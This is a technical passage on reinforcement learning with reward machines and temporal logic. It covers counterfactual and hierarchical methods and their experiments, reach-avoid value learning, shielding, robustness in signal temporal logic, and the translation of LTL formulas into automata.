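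The cancellation depends on the potentials of the terminal states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that they must all be 0 if runs have a finite length. A designer might discourage breakages by giving them their own terminal state with a potential of −5. That would reduce the bonus for a breakage by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which changes the task in the same way as adding a penalty of 4.5. The designer may want this change. In the earlier choice between a risky shortcut and a safe detour, the agent would start to prefer the detour at a risk of about 7 per cent instead of 41 per cent.

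The guarantee covers which policy is optimal, not how quickly an agent finds it. If every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5, the first breakage from u₀ raises its entry to 0.45, while the first idle step raises its entry to only 0.045. Early in training, breaking decorations can therefore look like the better choice. The potentials also don't depend on distance within a stage, so an agent without coffee earns 0.09 per step whether it walks towards the coffee machine or away from it.

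This form of shaping works only for simple reward machines, because the planning problem contains no environment states or actions. *RECREG* (2026), a study of methods for keeping agents safe during learning, found that in one test this shaping slightly destabilised learning and the agent converged to a suboptimal policy. In the same test, an alternative based on the length of the shortest path through the automaton made learning more stable and led to an optimal policy.

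### The experiments of 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four environments and published the results in a journal in 2022. The four tasks in the office world were delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, all without breaking a decoration. The agents switched to the next task after every episode. In 60 independent trials, CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning. HRM improved faster at first but settled on suboptimal policies. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse under most settings, and the researchers were not certain why.

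CRM and HRM have an advantage when learning several tasks at once, since a step taken while fetching the mail also updates the values for the coffee task. To check whether the methods also help with a single task, the researchers ran another 60 trials on the hardest one, delivering both coffee and mail. CRM still beat Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

The second environment was a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, such as making a bridge by getting iron and wood, in either order, and then using a factory. The researchers generated ten maps and ran six trials on each. The methods ranked similarly to how they had in the office, but the gap between plain Q-learning and the methods that use the machine was much larger. The researchers called Q-learning alone "hopeless" on these tasks, given their longer sequences and fewer rewards.

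The water world is a box of moving coloured balls. Their positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents could not use a table and instead used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks. The ten tasks required touching balls in certain orders, and in the strictest ones touching any wrong colour meant failure. On ten maps with two trials each, CRM agents performed best, while HRM agents again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance. Shaping hurt every method when the agents learned all ten tasks together. QRM performed about as well as CRM, using a separate network with six layers of 64 units for each machine state, while CRM used a single network with three layers of 1,024 units.

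The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In the first of two tasks, the robot had to run back and forth between points A and B as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using large forces. All methods used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy method for continuous actions. Over 20 runs, CRM agents completed about 9 laps on average by the end of training and HRM agents about 6. The HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached A or B and overshot, since its sub-policy earned no extra reward for slowing down. The CRM robot learned to brake before the turn. Plain DDPG did no better than a random policy even after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days.

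The researchers designed the second task to suit HRM. The robot had to run past B, C, D and E to F, and it received the reward of 1,000 only for reaching F. Every intermediate point ends a stage, so HRM gives the robot frequent bonuses, and running fast through one stage also prepares it well for the next. HRM robots reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM helped DDPG in some runs, which reached F in 120 steps, but it was unreliable. In the lap task, a robot heading for B might happen to reach A and learn from the lap it would have completed had it been in another machine state. The run to F offers no such chance rewards, because no machine state gives a reward until the robot reaches F, and by then it has passed all the other points.

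The size of HRM's shortfall depends partly on the measure. If an optimal policy takes 100 steps and HRM takes 104, HRM earns 96 per cent of the optimal reward per step, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is only 66 per cent of the optimum. The 2018 experiments used discounted return. The 2022 experiments used reward per step, and HRM still fell short of CRM in most of them. All these tests used simulated environments in which the labelling function made no errors.

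CRM makes one update per machine state at every step, and HRM makes one per edge, so both usually need more computing time than the baseline. The average training times were:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
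| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, run to F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The extra computation is greatest with many tasks because the agent generates experiences for every state of every task's machine. A computer can make these updates in parallel, which partly explains why the difference is small in the single-task water world. The extra computation is easiest to justify when real steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

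### Larger machines and better use of experience

Replaying every machine state becomes impractical when there are too many. If an agent has to complete n subtasks in any order, the machine needs 2ⁿ states to record which ones are done, so twenty subtasks need over a million states. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, 2025) attach an agenda of remaining subtasks to the machine's states and couple a state to each subtask on the agenda. Their algorithm, QCoRM, splits the learning problem by subtask but, unlike HRM, still guarantees a globally optimal policy when it stores values in tables. It scaled better than the baselines in four domains, including ones with continuous states and actions.

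*About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines so that tasks can include time limits, and replays each transition with different clock values and waiting times. This replay led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in taxi and frozen-lake tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) updates every machine state, as QRM does, and keeps QRM's convergence guarantee, but needs no explicit labelling function. The agent uses only the state and reward that the environment supplies.

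CRM can't create a reward if nothing the agent has done would be rewarded in any machine state, which is why it struggled with the run to F. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, a method that relabels a failed run as a success at reaching whatever goal the agent reached. The agent first copies a run once for every automaton state and then relabels the copies, which gives two artificial runs per state. An automaton can represent conditions that ordinary hindsight replay can't, such as reaching a goal while avoiding certain objects.

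*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shaping method that checks the agent's success rate after every block of episodes and revises the rewards for progress if the rate is too low. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds when the potentials change over time, but it doesn't cover other changes to the reward.

Theoretical work has produced bounds on regret, the total reward a learner loses during training compared with an optimal policy. Lin and Zhang, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study machines whose moves can be random. For an environment with O observations, A actions and runs of H steps, their bound after T steps grows as √(HOAT) if T is large enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, which covers only deterministic machines, grows as H√(OAT), which is ten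 times larger for runs of 100 steps. The new bound doesn't depend on the number of machine states, so in principle a more detailed specification need not make learning slower. But T must be at least H³O³A², which is 16 trillion steps for 100 observations, four actions and runs of 100 steps, so the result has little bearing on training runs of realistic length.

### Several objectives at once

The methods so far assume a single reward. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each objective its own reward machine and combine the machines into one. Each combined state lists the current state of every component machine, and the reward is a list with one number per objective. The agent looks for the Pareto front, the outcomes that no policy can improve on for one objective without doing worse on another,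 so it doesn't need fixed weights for the objectives.

The combined machine can grow quickly, since five machines with four states each have 1,024 combinations. But some combinations can never occur. If one machine is in a certain state only when the agent has just pressed button A, and another only when it has just pressed button B, the two can't be in those states together. Removing impossible combinations reduced the machines in the experiments from 9–16 states to 5–10.

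CRM is easy to apply here because the combined machine still determines the next state and all the rewards for any transition. Aronis and colleagues added it to Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of possible outcomes for each state and action instead of a single value. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with two buttons. The two objectives were to press A, B, B and to press B, A, A. In different versions of the task, completing a sequence ended the run, gave a reward once and let the run continue, or gave a reward every time. They trained each agent for 50,000 steps and repeated the training with 30 random seeds.

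In the simplest versions of the task, Pareto Q-learning found all the optimal outcomes with or without CRM, but it found them sooner with CRM. The difference was much larger when the first sequence gave a reward only once, the second gave one every time, and the run never ended on its own. An optimal agent can then complete the second sequence any number of times before completing the first, and each number gives a different trade-off. Pareto Q-learning with CRM recovered the whole Pareto front, while the plain version found only a couple of points on it. The plain agent discovered one good policy early, and its estimates for the alternatives always lagged behind, so it discarded them as inferior.

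The results were mixed when both sequences gave a reward every time. CRM again recovered the full front, while the plain version missed the front's extremes and exact centre. But when the researchers ran the learned policies with a limit of 200 steps, many of the CRM policies produced nearly the same results, because they were optimized for endless runs. CRM therefore scored lower on the number of distinct trade-offs and the range of outcomes they covered, but it scored higher on average utility across different weightings of the objectives. Training took 7.5 minutes with CRM and 3 minutes without it. The environment was deterministic and had only 25 cells, so it is still unclear how well the approach scales.

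HRM and automated shaping do not extend as naturally to multiple objectives. Shaping, for example, needs a single best value for each machine state, and there may not be one when the objectives conflict.

*Pareto Q-Learning with Reward Machines* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) combines Pareto Q-learning with QRM and also reports faster convergence than on the product MDP. In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (2026), the same researchers use this kind of learning to help people understand an existing agent. A user who wonders why a robot walks so close to a cliff can write a preference for safer cells as a temporal-logic formula. One reward machine rewards the agent for following its original policy, and another for respecting the preference. The learner produces several policies that trade off the two, so the user can see how far the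 robot would have to depart from its usual route.

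## Reach-avoid objectives: reaching a goal without entering a failure state

Each stage of the coffee errand is a reach-avoid objective. The agent must reach a set of goal states (the coffee machine or the office) without first entering a set of failure states (the decorations). Longer tasks are often chains of these objectives.

Control engineers approach these problems with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which uses the equations of motion to compute the states from which a vehicle can reach its goal without failing. The method usually works on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is practical only up to about five. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) adapts the method's central idea to Q-learning.

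### Sets of states and signed margins

The reach-avoid set contains every state from which some sequence of actions leads to the goal without entering the failure set at any step up to arrival. This set can differ from the overlap between the states from which the agent can reach the goal and those from which it can stay safe forever. If a decoration that the agent must not hit blocks the only door to the office, an agent in the corridor can reach the office by hitting the decoration, or stay safe by standing still, but it can't reach the office safely. Conversely, a glider that must not touch the ground can't stay safe forever, but it may be able to fly through a target ring before it comes down.

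Hsu and colleagues describe the two sets with two signed margins. The goal margin l(s) is positive outside the goal and zero or negative inside it. The failure margin g(s) is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative outside it. Signed distances are a natural choice for both. The value of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is then:

min over τ of max { l(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of g(s_κ) }

For each possible arrival time τ, the formula takes the larger of the goal margin at τ and the worst failure margin up to τ. The value of the run is the lowest of these results, and it is zero or negative exactly when the run succeeds.

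Suppose a run has goal margins of 3, 1 and −1 and failure margins of −2, −1 and −2. At the third state, the goal margin and the largest failure margin so far are both −1, so the run's value is −1 and it succeeds. If the middle failure margin is 0.5 instead, the agent has hit something on the way, and the run's value is 0.5. Adding up the failure margins would give −2 + 0.5 − 2 = −3.5, so the two safe moments would outweigh the collision. Safe behaviour before or after the collision can't offset it when the maximum is used.

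### The discounted backup

If each action has a single, certain outcome, the best achievable value satisfies this equation, where the inner minimum runs over the states s′ that the agent can move to:

V(s) = max { g(s), min { l(s), min V(s′) } }

Learning from this equation directly is unreliable because it can have several solutions. Take a state with l = 2 and g = −1 where the agent can only wait. It never reaches the goal, so the correct value is 2. But the equation becomes V = max {−1, min {2, V}}, which every number from −1 to 2 satisfies, including negative ones that wrongly indicate success. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ below 1:

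V(s) = (1 − γ) max { l(s), g(s) } + γ max { g(s), min { l(s), min V(s′) } }

We can read this as the run ending at the current state with probability 1 − γ and continuing with probability γ. With γ = 0.9, the equation for the waiting state becomes V = 0.2 + 0.9V, whose only solution is V = 2.

The update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates of V closer together. If two estimates differ by at most d in every state, taking a minimum or maximum with the same fixed number can't increase that difference. The factor γ then reduces it to at most γd, and the other term is the same for both estimates. Repeated updates therefore approach a single solution, and tabular Q-learning with this update converges under the usual conditions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses discounting for the same reason.

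Consider a corridor of four cells with a pit at one end and the goal at the other. The agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. With γ = 0.9 and starting values of max {l, g}, updating all the cells at once gives:

| | Cell 0 (pit) | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal margin l | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Failure margin g | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Starting value | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
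| After one update | 2.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| After two updates | 1.29 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| After three updates | 1.2 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |

In the second update, for example, the best neighbour of cell 1 is cell 2, with a value of −0.8, so cell 1's new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. The values don't change after the third update. The pit's value stays positive because its failure margin is positive, even though the agent could walk from there to the goal.

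Discounting makes the result cautious. With γ = 0.6, cell 1 has a value of 0.68, which indicates failure even though the goal is two safe steps away. The value is negative only if γ is above about 0.78. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set never contains a state from which success is impossible and that, under mild conditions, it grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1. In most of their experiments they raised γ gradually, because starting at 0.99 made learning extremely slow.

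### The experiments of 2021

Hsu and colleagues first compared their reach-avoid method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a particle that moves upwards at a constant speed and can steer only sideways. The particle had to reach a target box without hitting any of three obstacles. The ordinary learner got a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for colliding. With a penalty of 1 it learned a reasonable policy, although its paths often passed close to the obstacles, and with a penalty of 0.1 it learned slowly. The reach-avoid learner needed no penalty and succeeded more often. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, ordinary learners failed to steer around them from the central region, even when a collision ended the run, while the reach-avoid learner was right about nearly every starting point.

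The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from the minimum and maximum. The reach-avoid learner received two informative margins at every step, whereas the ordinary learner received a signal only at the target or an obstacle. The discount factors also differed, at 0.9999 and 0.95.

For larger problems, the researchers estimated the values with a neural network. They then ran the learned policy from many starting states and counted false successes, where the network predicted success but the policy failed, and false failures, where the reverse happened:

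| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game with two cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The proof rules out false successes when the values are exact, but it doesn't cover the network's errors. In the pursuit game, an attacker car tries to reach a target before a pursuer car catches it. The researchers also compared the pursuer's learned policy with 59,049 fixed sequences of actions. In 33 per cent of the sampled starts from which the attacker won under the learned policies, at least one of these sequences would have stopped the attacker.

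The remedy was to check the learned policy in simulation rather than trust it. Before the agent takes a proposed action, a simulator checks whether the learned policy could still reach the goal safely from the resulting state. If it could not, the agent follows the learned policy instead of taking that action. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, though the result depends on the simulator being accurate.

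### Success probability, penalties and caps on failure

When actions have random outcomes, designers often confuse three objectives: maximising the probability of success, penalising failure, and limiting the probability of failure. Suppose route A succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and fails in 10 per cent. Route B succeeds in 70 per cent, fails in 2 per cent and otherwise runs out of time. With a reward of 1 for success, a penalty of L for failure and no discounting, the expected return is 0.9 − 0.1L for A and 0.7 − 0.02L for B, and the two are equal at L = 2.5.

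| Objective | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the success probability | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Reward 1, penalty 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | A |
| Reward 1, penalty 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Fail in at most 5% of runs | 10%, not allowed | 2%, allowed | B |

An agent that maximises only its probability of success counts a crash and a timeout as equally bad. If crashes carry a penalty, a policy can still accept more of them when it gains enough in return, as in the earlier choice between a shortcut and a detour. A 5 per cent cap on the probability of a crash limits this trade-off, but gives the agent no reason to reduce the risk further once it is below the cap.

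The cap selects B only if the agent must always take the same route. If the agent takes A in 37.5 per cent of runs and B in the rest, it fails in exactly 5 per cent of all runs and succeeds in 77.5 per cent, more often than with B alone. A fixed penalty can't single out this mixture, because at L = 2.5 every mixture of the two routes has the same value. The mixture may be less safe than the designer intended, since every run on A carries a 10 per cent risk of failure.

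The usual framework for capping the failure probability is the constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a threshold. Algorithms typically learn a penalty that rises while the cost is over the threshold and falls while it is under. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that such methods satisfy the constraint only on average. The threshold is a cap on the failure probability only if every failed run costs exactly 1. If each step in the failure set costs 1, an expected cost of 0.05 could mean that 5 per cent of runs spend one step there or that 1 per cent spend five steps there.

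### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

Many tasks also involve a cost such as fuel or battery charge. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) looks for the lowest-cost policy among those that reach the goal safely. Optimizing a weighted sum of progress and cost may produce a different policy. A fixed cap on cost makes the task impossible if the cap is too low and has no effect on the policy if it is too high.

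The RC-PPO algorithm adds two entries to the state: a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered the failure set, and a budget from which it deducts the cost of each step. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal with the flag clear and the budget at or above zero, so the lowest-cost policy is the one that succeeds with the smallest starting budget. In simulated tests, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as existing methods, at up to 57 per cent lower cost. It assumes that taking the same action in the same state always has the same outcome.

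*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. The designer chooses a probability p, and the policy must minimize expected cost while succeeding with probability at least p. In the two-route example, only route A qualifies at p = 0.8, but both routes qualify at p = 0.6, so the policy takes the one with the lower expected cost.

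Pan and colleagues set the failure margin g to M inside the failure set and −M elsewhere, where M is a positive constant. The goal margin l is −M inside the goal and can be any positive number elsewhere. For a given policy, the value is the solution of:

V(s) = max { g(s), min { l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }

The expectation E is taken over both the policy's choice of action and the random outcome. This update is also a contraction. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(s) is negative, the policy succeeds from s with probability at least −V(s)/M. They call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

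The bound can be far below the true probability. Suppose route A takes 200 steps, all of its 10 per cent risk of failure falls on the last step, M = 1 and γ = 0.999. Before discounting, the last step is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. Discounting over 200 steps brings this to −0.65, so the certificate guarantees only 65 per cent, although the true probability is 90 per cent. If the route takes 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 29 per cent. The bound is loose because it subtracts failures from successes and because discounting shrinks the value of a distant goal.

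To correct for the distance to the goal, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. In the 200-step example, this raises the estimate from 0.65 to 0.8. They use the corrected estimate to guide training but do not claim that it is a certified bound.

In states where this estimate is at least p, each update of the RAPCPO algorithm tries to both lower the cost and improve the chance of success. If the two changes conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. In all other states, it tries only to improve the chance of success.

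With the same amount of training, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78 per cent of runs in a point-robot task and 89 per cent in a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO. In tests on two simulated robots with 10 per cent random noise in their actions, RAPCPO's average cost was 43.2 for a one-legged hopper and 42.7 for a two-legged runner. The lowest-cost competing method averaged 56.9 and 51.4, but according to Pan and colleagues, it often kept costs low by not finishing the task. The constrained methods had to meet a cost limit based on RAPCPO's results, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

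The goal margin made a large difference. When the researchers replaced their update with one that gives a signal only at the goal, success rates across four tasks fell from 78–94 per cent to 32–47 per cent. The choice of p mattered less than its definition suggests. The main experiments used p = 0.5, but in tests on the hopper, every setting from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Settings from 0.8 upwards increased the cost sharply for little gain. In practice, p is therefore a rough control. The theorem applies to exact values and not to a network's estimates, so the evidence that a trained policy is reliable comes from its measured success rate.

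Rao and colleagues combine a safety margin with an ordinary reward rather than with a goal. Their update caps the value of future rewards at the safety value of the current policy, so an agent can't make up for a predicted violation by collecting more reward. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained policies had almost no safety violations.

### Shielding during learning

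An agent may fail thousands of times during training before it learns a safe policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) prevent these failures with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions from the first training step. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

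Before training, the designer computes the shield from two automata. One represents the safety condition, and the other describes how the environment can respond to each action. Together they define a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment determines what happens. An algorithm finds every state of this game from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

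Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. A rule that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at that level, and the tank might then fill before the valve could be closed.

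The shield's model must include every possible outcome, but it doesn't need their probabilities. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) extends shielding to environments whose workings are unknown.

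In the experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the car, grid-world and water-tank tasks. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's performance. Computing the shield took at most two seconds in the grid-world, car and water-tank tasks. The models for these tasks were small, and the grid-world models were exact.

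A post-posed shield always corrects unsafe actions, so the agent may never learn to avoid them, and the shield has to stay in place after training. Shields of this kind also allow no risk. If the only two routes to the goal both carry some risk, the shield would block both, and the agent would stay where it is and never reach the goal.

### Margins for richer formulas

Signal temporal logic applies the idea of margins to a much wider range of specifications. Its formulas describe quantities that change over time, such as distances and speeds, and can include time windows, as in "reach the office within 60 seconds and always stay half a metre away from people". Each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes this value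 as roughly the distance by which the run could change before the verdict changes. The rules for computing it are:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ in the time window |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ in the time window |
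| φ until ψ | the best moment t in the window, scored by the smaller of ψ at t and the worst value of φ up to t |

If a robot gets 0.2 metres inside the office in time and never comes closer than 0.8 metres to anyone, the two parts of the example have values of 0.2 and 0.3, and the robustness is the smaller value, 0.2. If its closest distance to a person is instead 0.4 metres, the robustness is −0.1.

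The reach-avoid value is a special case of robustness, since reversing the signs of both margins turns it into the robustness of "no failure until the goal", without a time limit. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses robustness in a Q-learning algorithm for systems with unknown dynamics. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) considers tasks that, like the coffee errand, require memory, such as visiting regions A and B within every window of three time units. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) covers the whole logic, including "until".

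Robustness depends on the units of measurement. The robustness of an "and" formula is the smaller of the values of its two parts, so expressing one distance in centimetres instead of metres can change which part determines the result. The sign stays the same, but the agent may try to improve a different part of its behaviour.

Maximising the average robustness can also favour a policy that satisfies the formula less often. For example, one policy might always satisfy the formula with a robustness of 0.1, while another satisfies it with a robustness of 1 in 80 per cent of runs and violates it with a robustness of −0.5 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 0.7.

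## From temporal-logic formulas to automata and rewards

Signal temporal logic scores how clearly a run satisfies a formula, while linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, determines only whether the run satisfies it. A program can still translate any LTL formula into an automaton and derive a reward from that automaton, so the designer can write a formula instead of a table of states and transitions.

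### Reading a formula

An LTL formula combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

| Operator | Read aloud | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at the following step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at this step or a later one |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step before that |

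A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. "Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two operators, since F φ means "true until φ" and G φ means "not eventually not φ".

Here are five formulas checked on two traces that contain the same events in opposite orders:

| Formula | Meaning | {coffee}, {}, {office} | {office}, {}, {coffee} |
|---|---|---|---|
| X X office | the office two steps from now | yes | no |
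| F coffee ∧ F office | both places, in any order | yes | yes |
| F (coffee ∧ F office) | coffee, and the office after that | yes | no |
| ¬office U coffee | no office before the coffee | yes | no |
| G ¬decoration | never a decoration | yes | yes |

"Until" is stronger in LTL than in English. The instruction "Don't enter the office until you have coffee" allows an agent to stay in the corridor forever, but the formula ¬office U coffee is false for that run because the agent never gets coffee. A designer who wants to allow such runs has to add "or always ¬office".

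### What part of a run can settle the matter

On a run that never ends, formulas differ in whether the agent's behaviour so far can confirm or refute them. Breaking one decoration permanently refutes the safety formula G ¬decoration, but no finite amount of careful walking confirms it. Reaching the office once confirms the guarantee (or co-safety) formula F office, but no finite delay refutes it. The recurrence formula G F dock requires the agent to visit its charging dock infinitely often, so no finite number of steps can confirm or refute it.

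The full errand, F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, is neither a safety nor a guarantee formula. Even after delivering the coffee without breaking a decoration, the agent can still break one later. If the designer cares about decorations only until the delivery, they can use ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)) instead. A delivery with no broken decorations then satisfies the formula, whatever happens afterwards.

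### The errand on finite runs

LTLf is LTL for finite traces. The last step has no successor, so X φ is false there for any φ. At that step, "not next office" is therefore true and "next not office" is false. LTLf adds a weak next operator, which is true at the last step for any φ. In LTL, G F dock requires the agent to be at the dock infinitely often, but in LTLf it requires only that the run end at the dock, because "eventually dock" at the last step can only mean "dock now".

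We can build an automaton for the errand by asking, after each set of propositions, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. If the agent reads {coffee} at the start, it still needs F office ∧ G ¬decoration. If it then reads {office}, only G ¬decoration remains. A decoration at any point makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Four different remainders can occur, and each becomes a state:

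| State | Still to satisfy | After {coffee} | After {office} | After {decoration} | After {} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁ | F office ∧ G ¬decoration | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂ | G ¬decoration | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃ | nothing can satisfy it | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

Only q₂ is accepting, because a run that stops there has completed the task. To get a reward machine, Alechina and Logan end the run in the accepting and violated states and add a reward to each move. If entering q₂ gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, the result is the coffee machine described earlier, with q₀ as u₀ and q₁ as u₁.

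The formula does not specify when the run ends, which affects the reward. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) follow Bacchus and colleagues in giving the reward at every step at which the run so far satisfies the formula. If the episode lasts 100 steps and the agent delivers at step 6, it collects 95 rewards for one coffee. If it then breaks a decoration at step 50, it keeps the 44 rewards it has already earned. De Giacomo and colleagues fix this with a proposition, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends. Adding "and eventually *Done*" to the formula delays the reward until then, so the agent gets it once, and only if the whole run satisfies the formula.

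LTLf cannot describe everything that a finite automaton can. For example, no LTLf formula can require the agent to pass a door an even number of times, but a two-state automaton can track this. An extension called LDLf allows regular expressions inside formulas and can express every task that a finite automaton can recognise.

### How large the automaton can get

The usual translation has two stages, and each can increase the number of states exponentially. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. A formula of length n can require about 2ⁿ states. The second stage makes the automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in, and an automaton with m states has up to 2ᵐ such sets. For n = 5, the worst case is about 32 states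 after the first stage and over 4 billion after the second. The product MDP grows by the same factor.

A formula's length also depends on how the designer writes it. For the version of the errand with coffee and mail, Alechina and Logan write out both orders of collection. A formula written this way for ten items would have to list 3.6 million orders, whereas the automaton needs only 1,024 states to track which items have been collected.

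Designers rarely do the translation by hand. Alechina and Logan list the tools LTLf2DFA, Lydia and Lisa for finite runs, and Spot and Owl for LTL. Lydia and Lisa keep the automata small by translating parts of a formula separately, shrinking the results and then combining them. Automata for typical specifications are far smaller than the worst case. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used 21 small benchmark problems with infinite runs. Twenty of the automata had at most nine states, and the largest, for a task with three kinds of coupon to collect and two kinds of penalty, had 25. Researchers chose these short formulas for experiments, so they are weak evidence of how large the automaton would be for a specification with dozens of clauses.

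### Acceptance on endless runs

A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run if the run takes at least one accepting transition infinitely often. An endless run has no last state to check, and requiring only one visit to an accepting state would let an agent visit its dock once and never return. A generalised Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting transitions, and a run must take a transition from each set infinitely often. In some versions, the accepting sets contain states instead of transitions.

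The frequency of these transitions doesn't matter. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a policy that is certain to make one every ten steps is better than a policy that makes one at every step in half of its runs and never makes any in the other half.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as F G dock, which requires the agent to stay at the dock for ever from some point on. The automaton would have to detect when the final stay begins, but at that moment the final stay looks the same as one that the agent will later end.

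Early work avoided this problem with deterministic Rabin automata, which have a list of pairs, each made up of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it takes the bad transitions only finitely often and some good transition infinitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded good transitions and penalised bad ones, with a separate reward function for each pair. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which choosing a pair in advance fails. An agent starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid and can either rest or move. Suppose a move takes it to either adjacent corner with equal probability. The task is to settle in either corner next to the start and never enter the one opposite it. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each pair's reward treats only one of the two permitted corners as the goal, so an agent that lands in the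 other has to move again and may enter the forbidden corner. An agent following one pair's reward can therefore reach its goal in at most two thirds of runs.

### One guess, made by the agent

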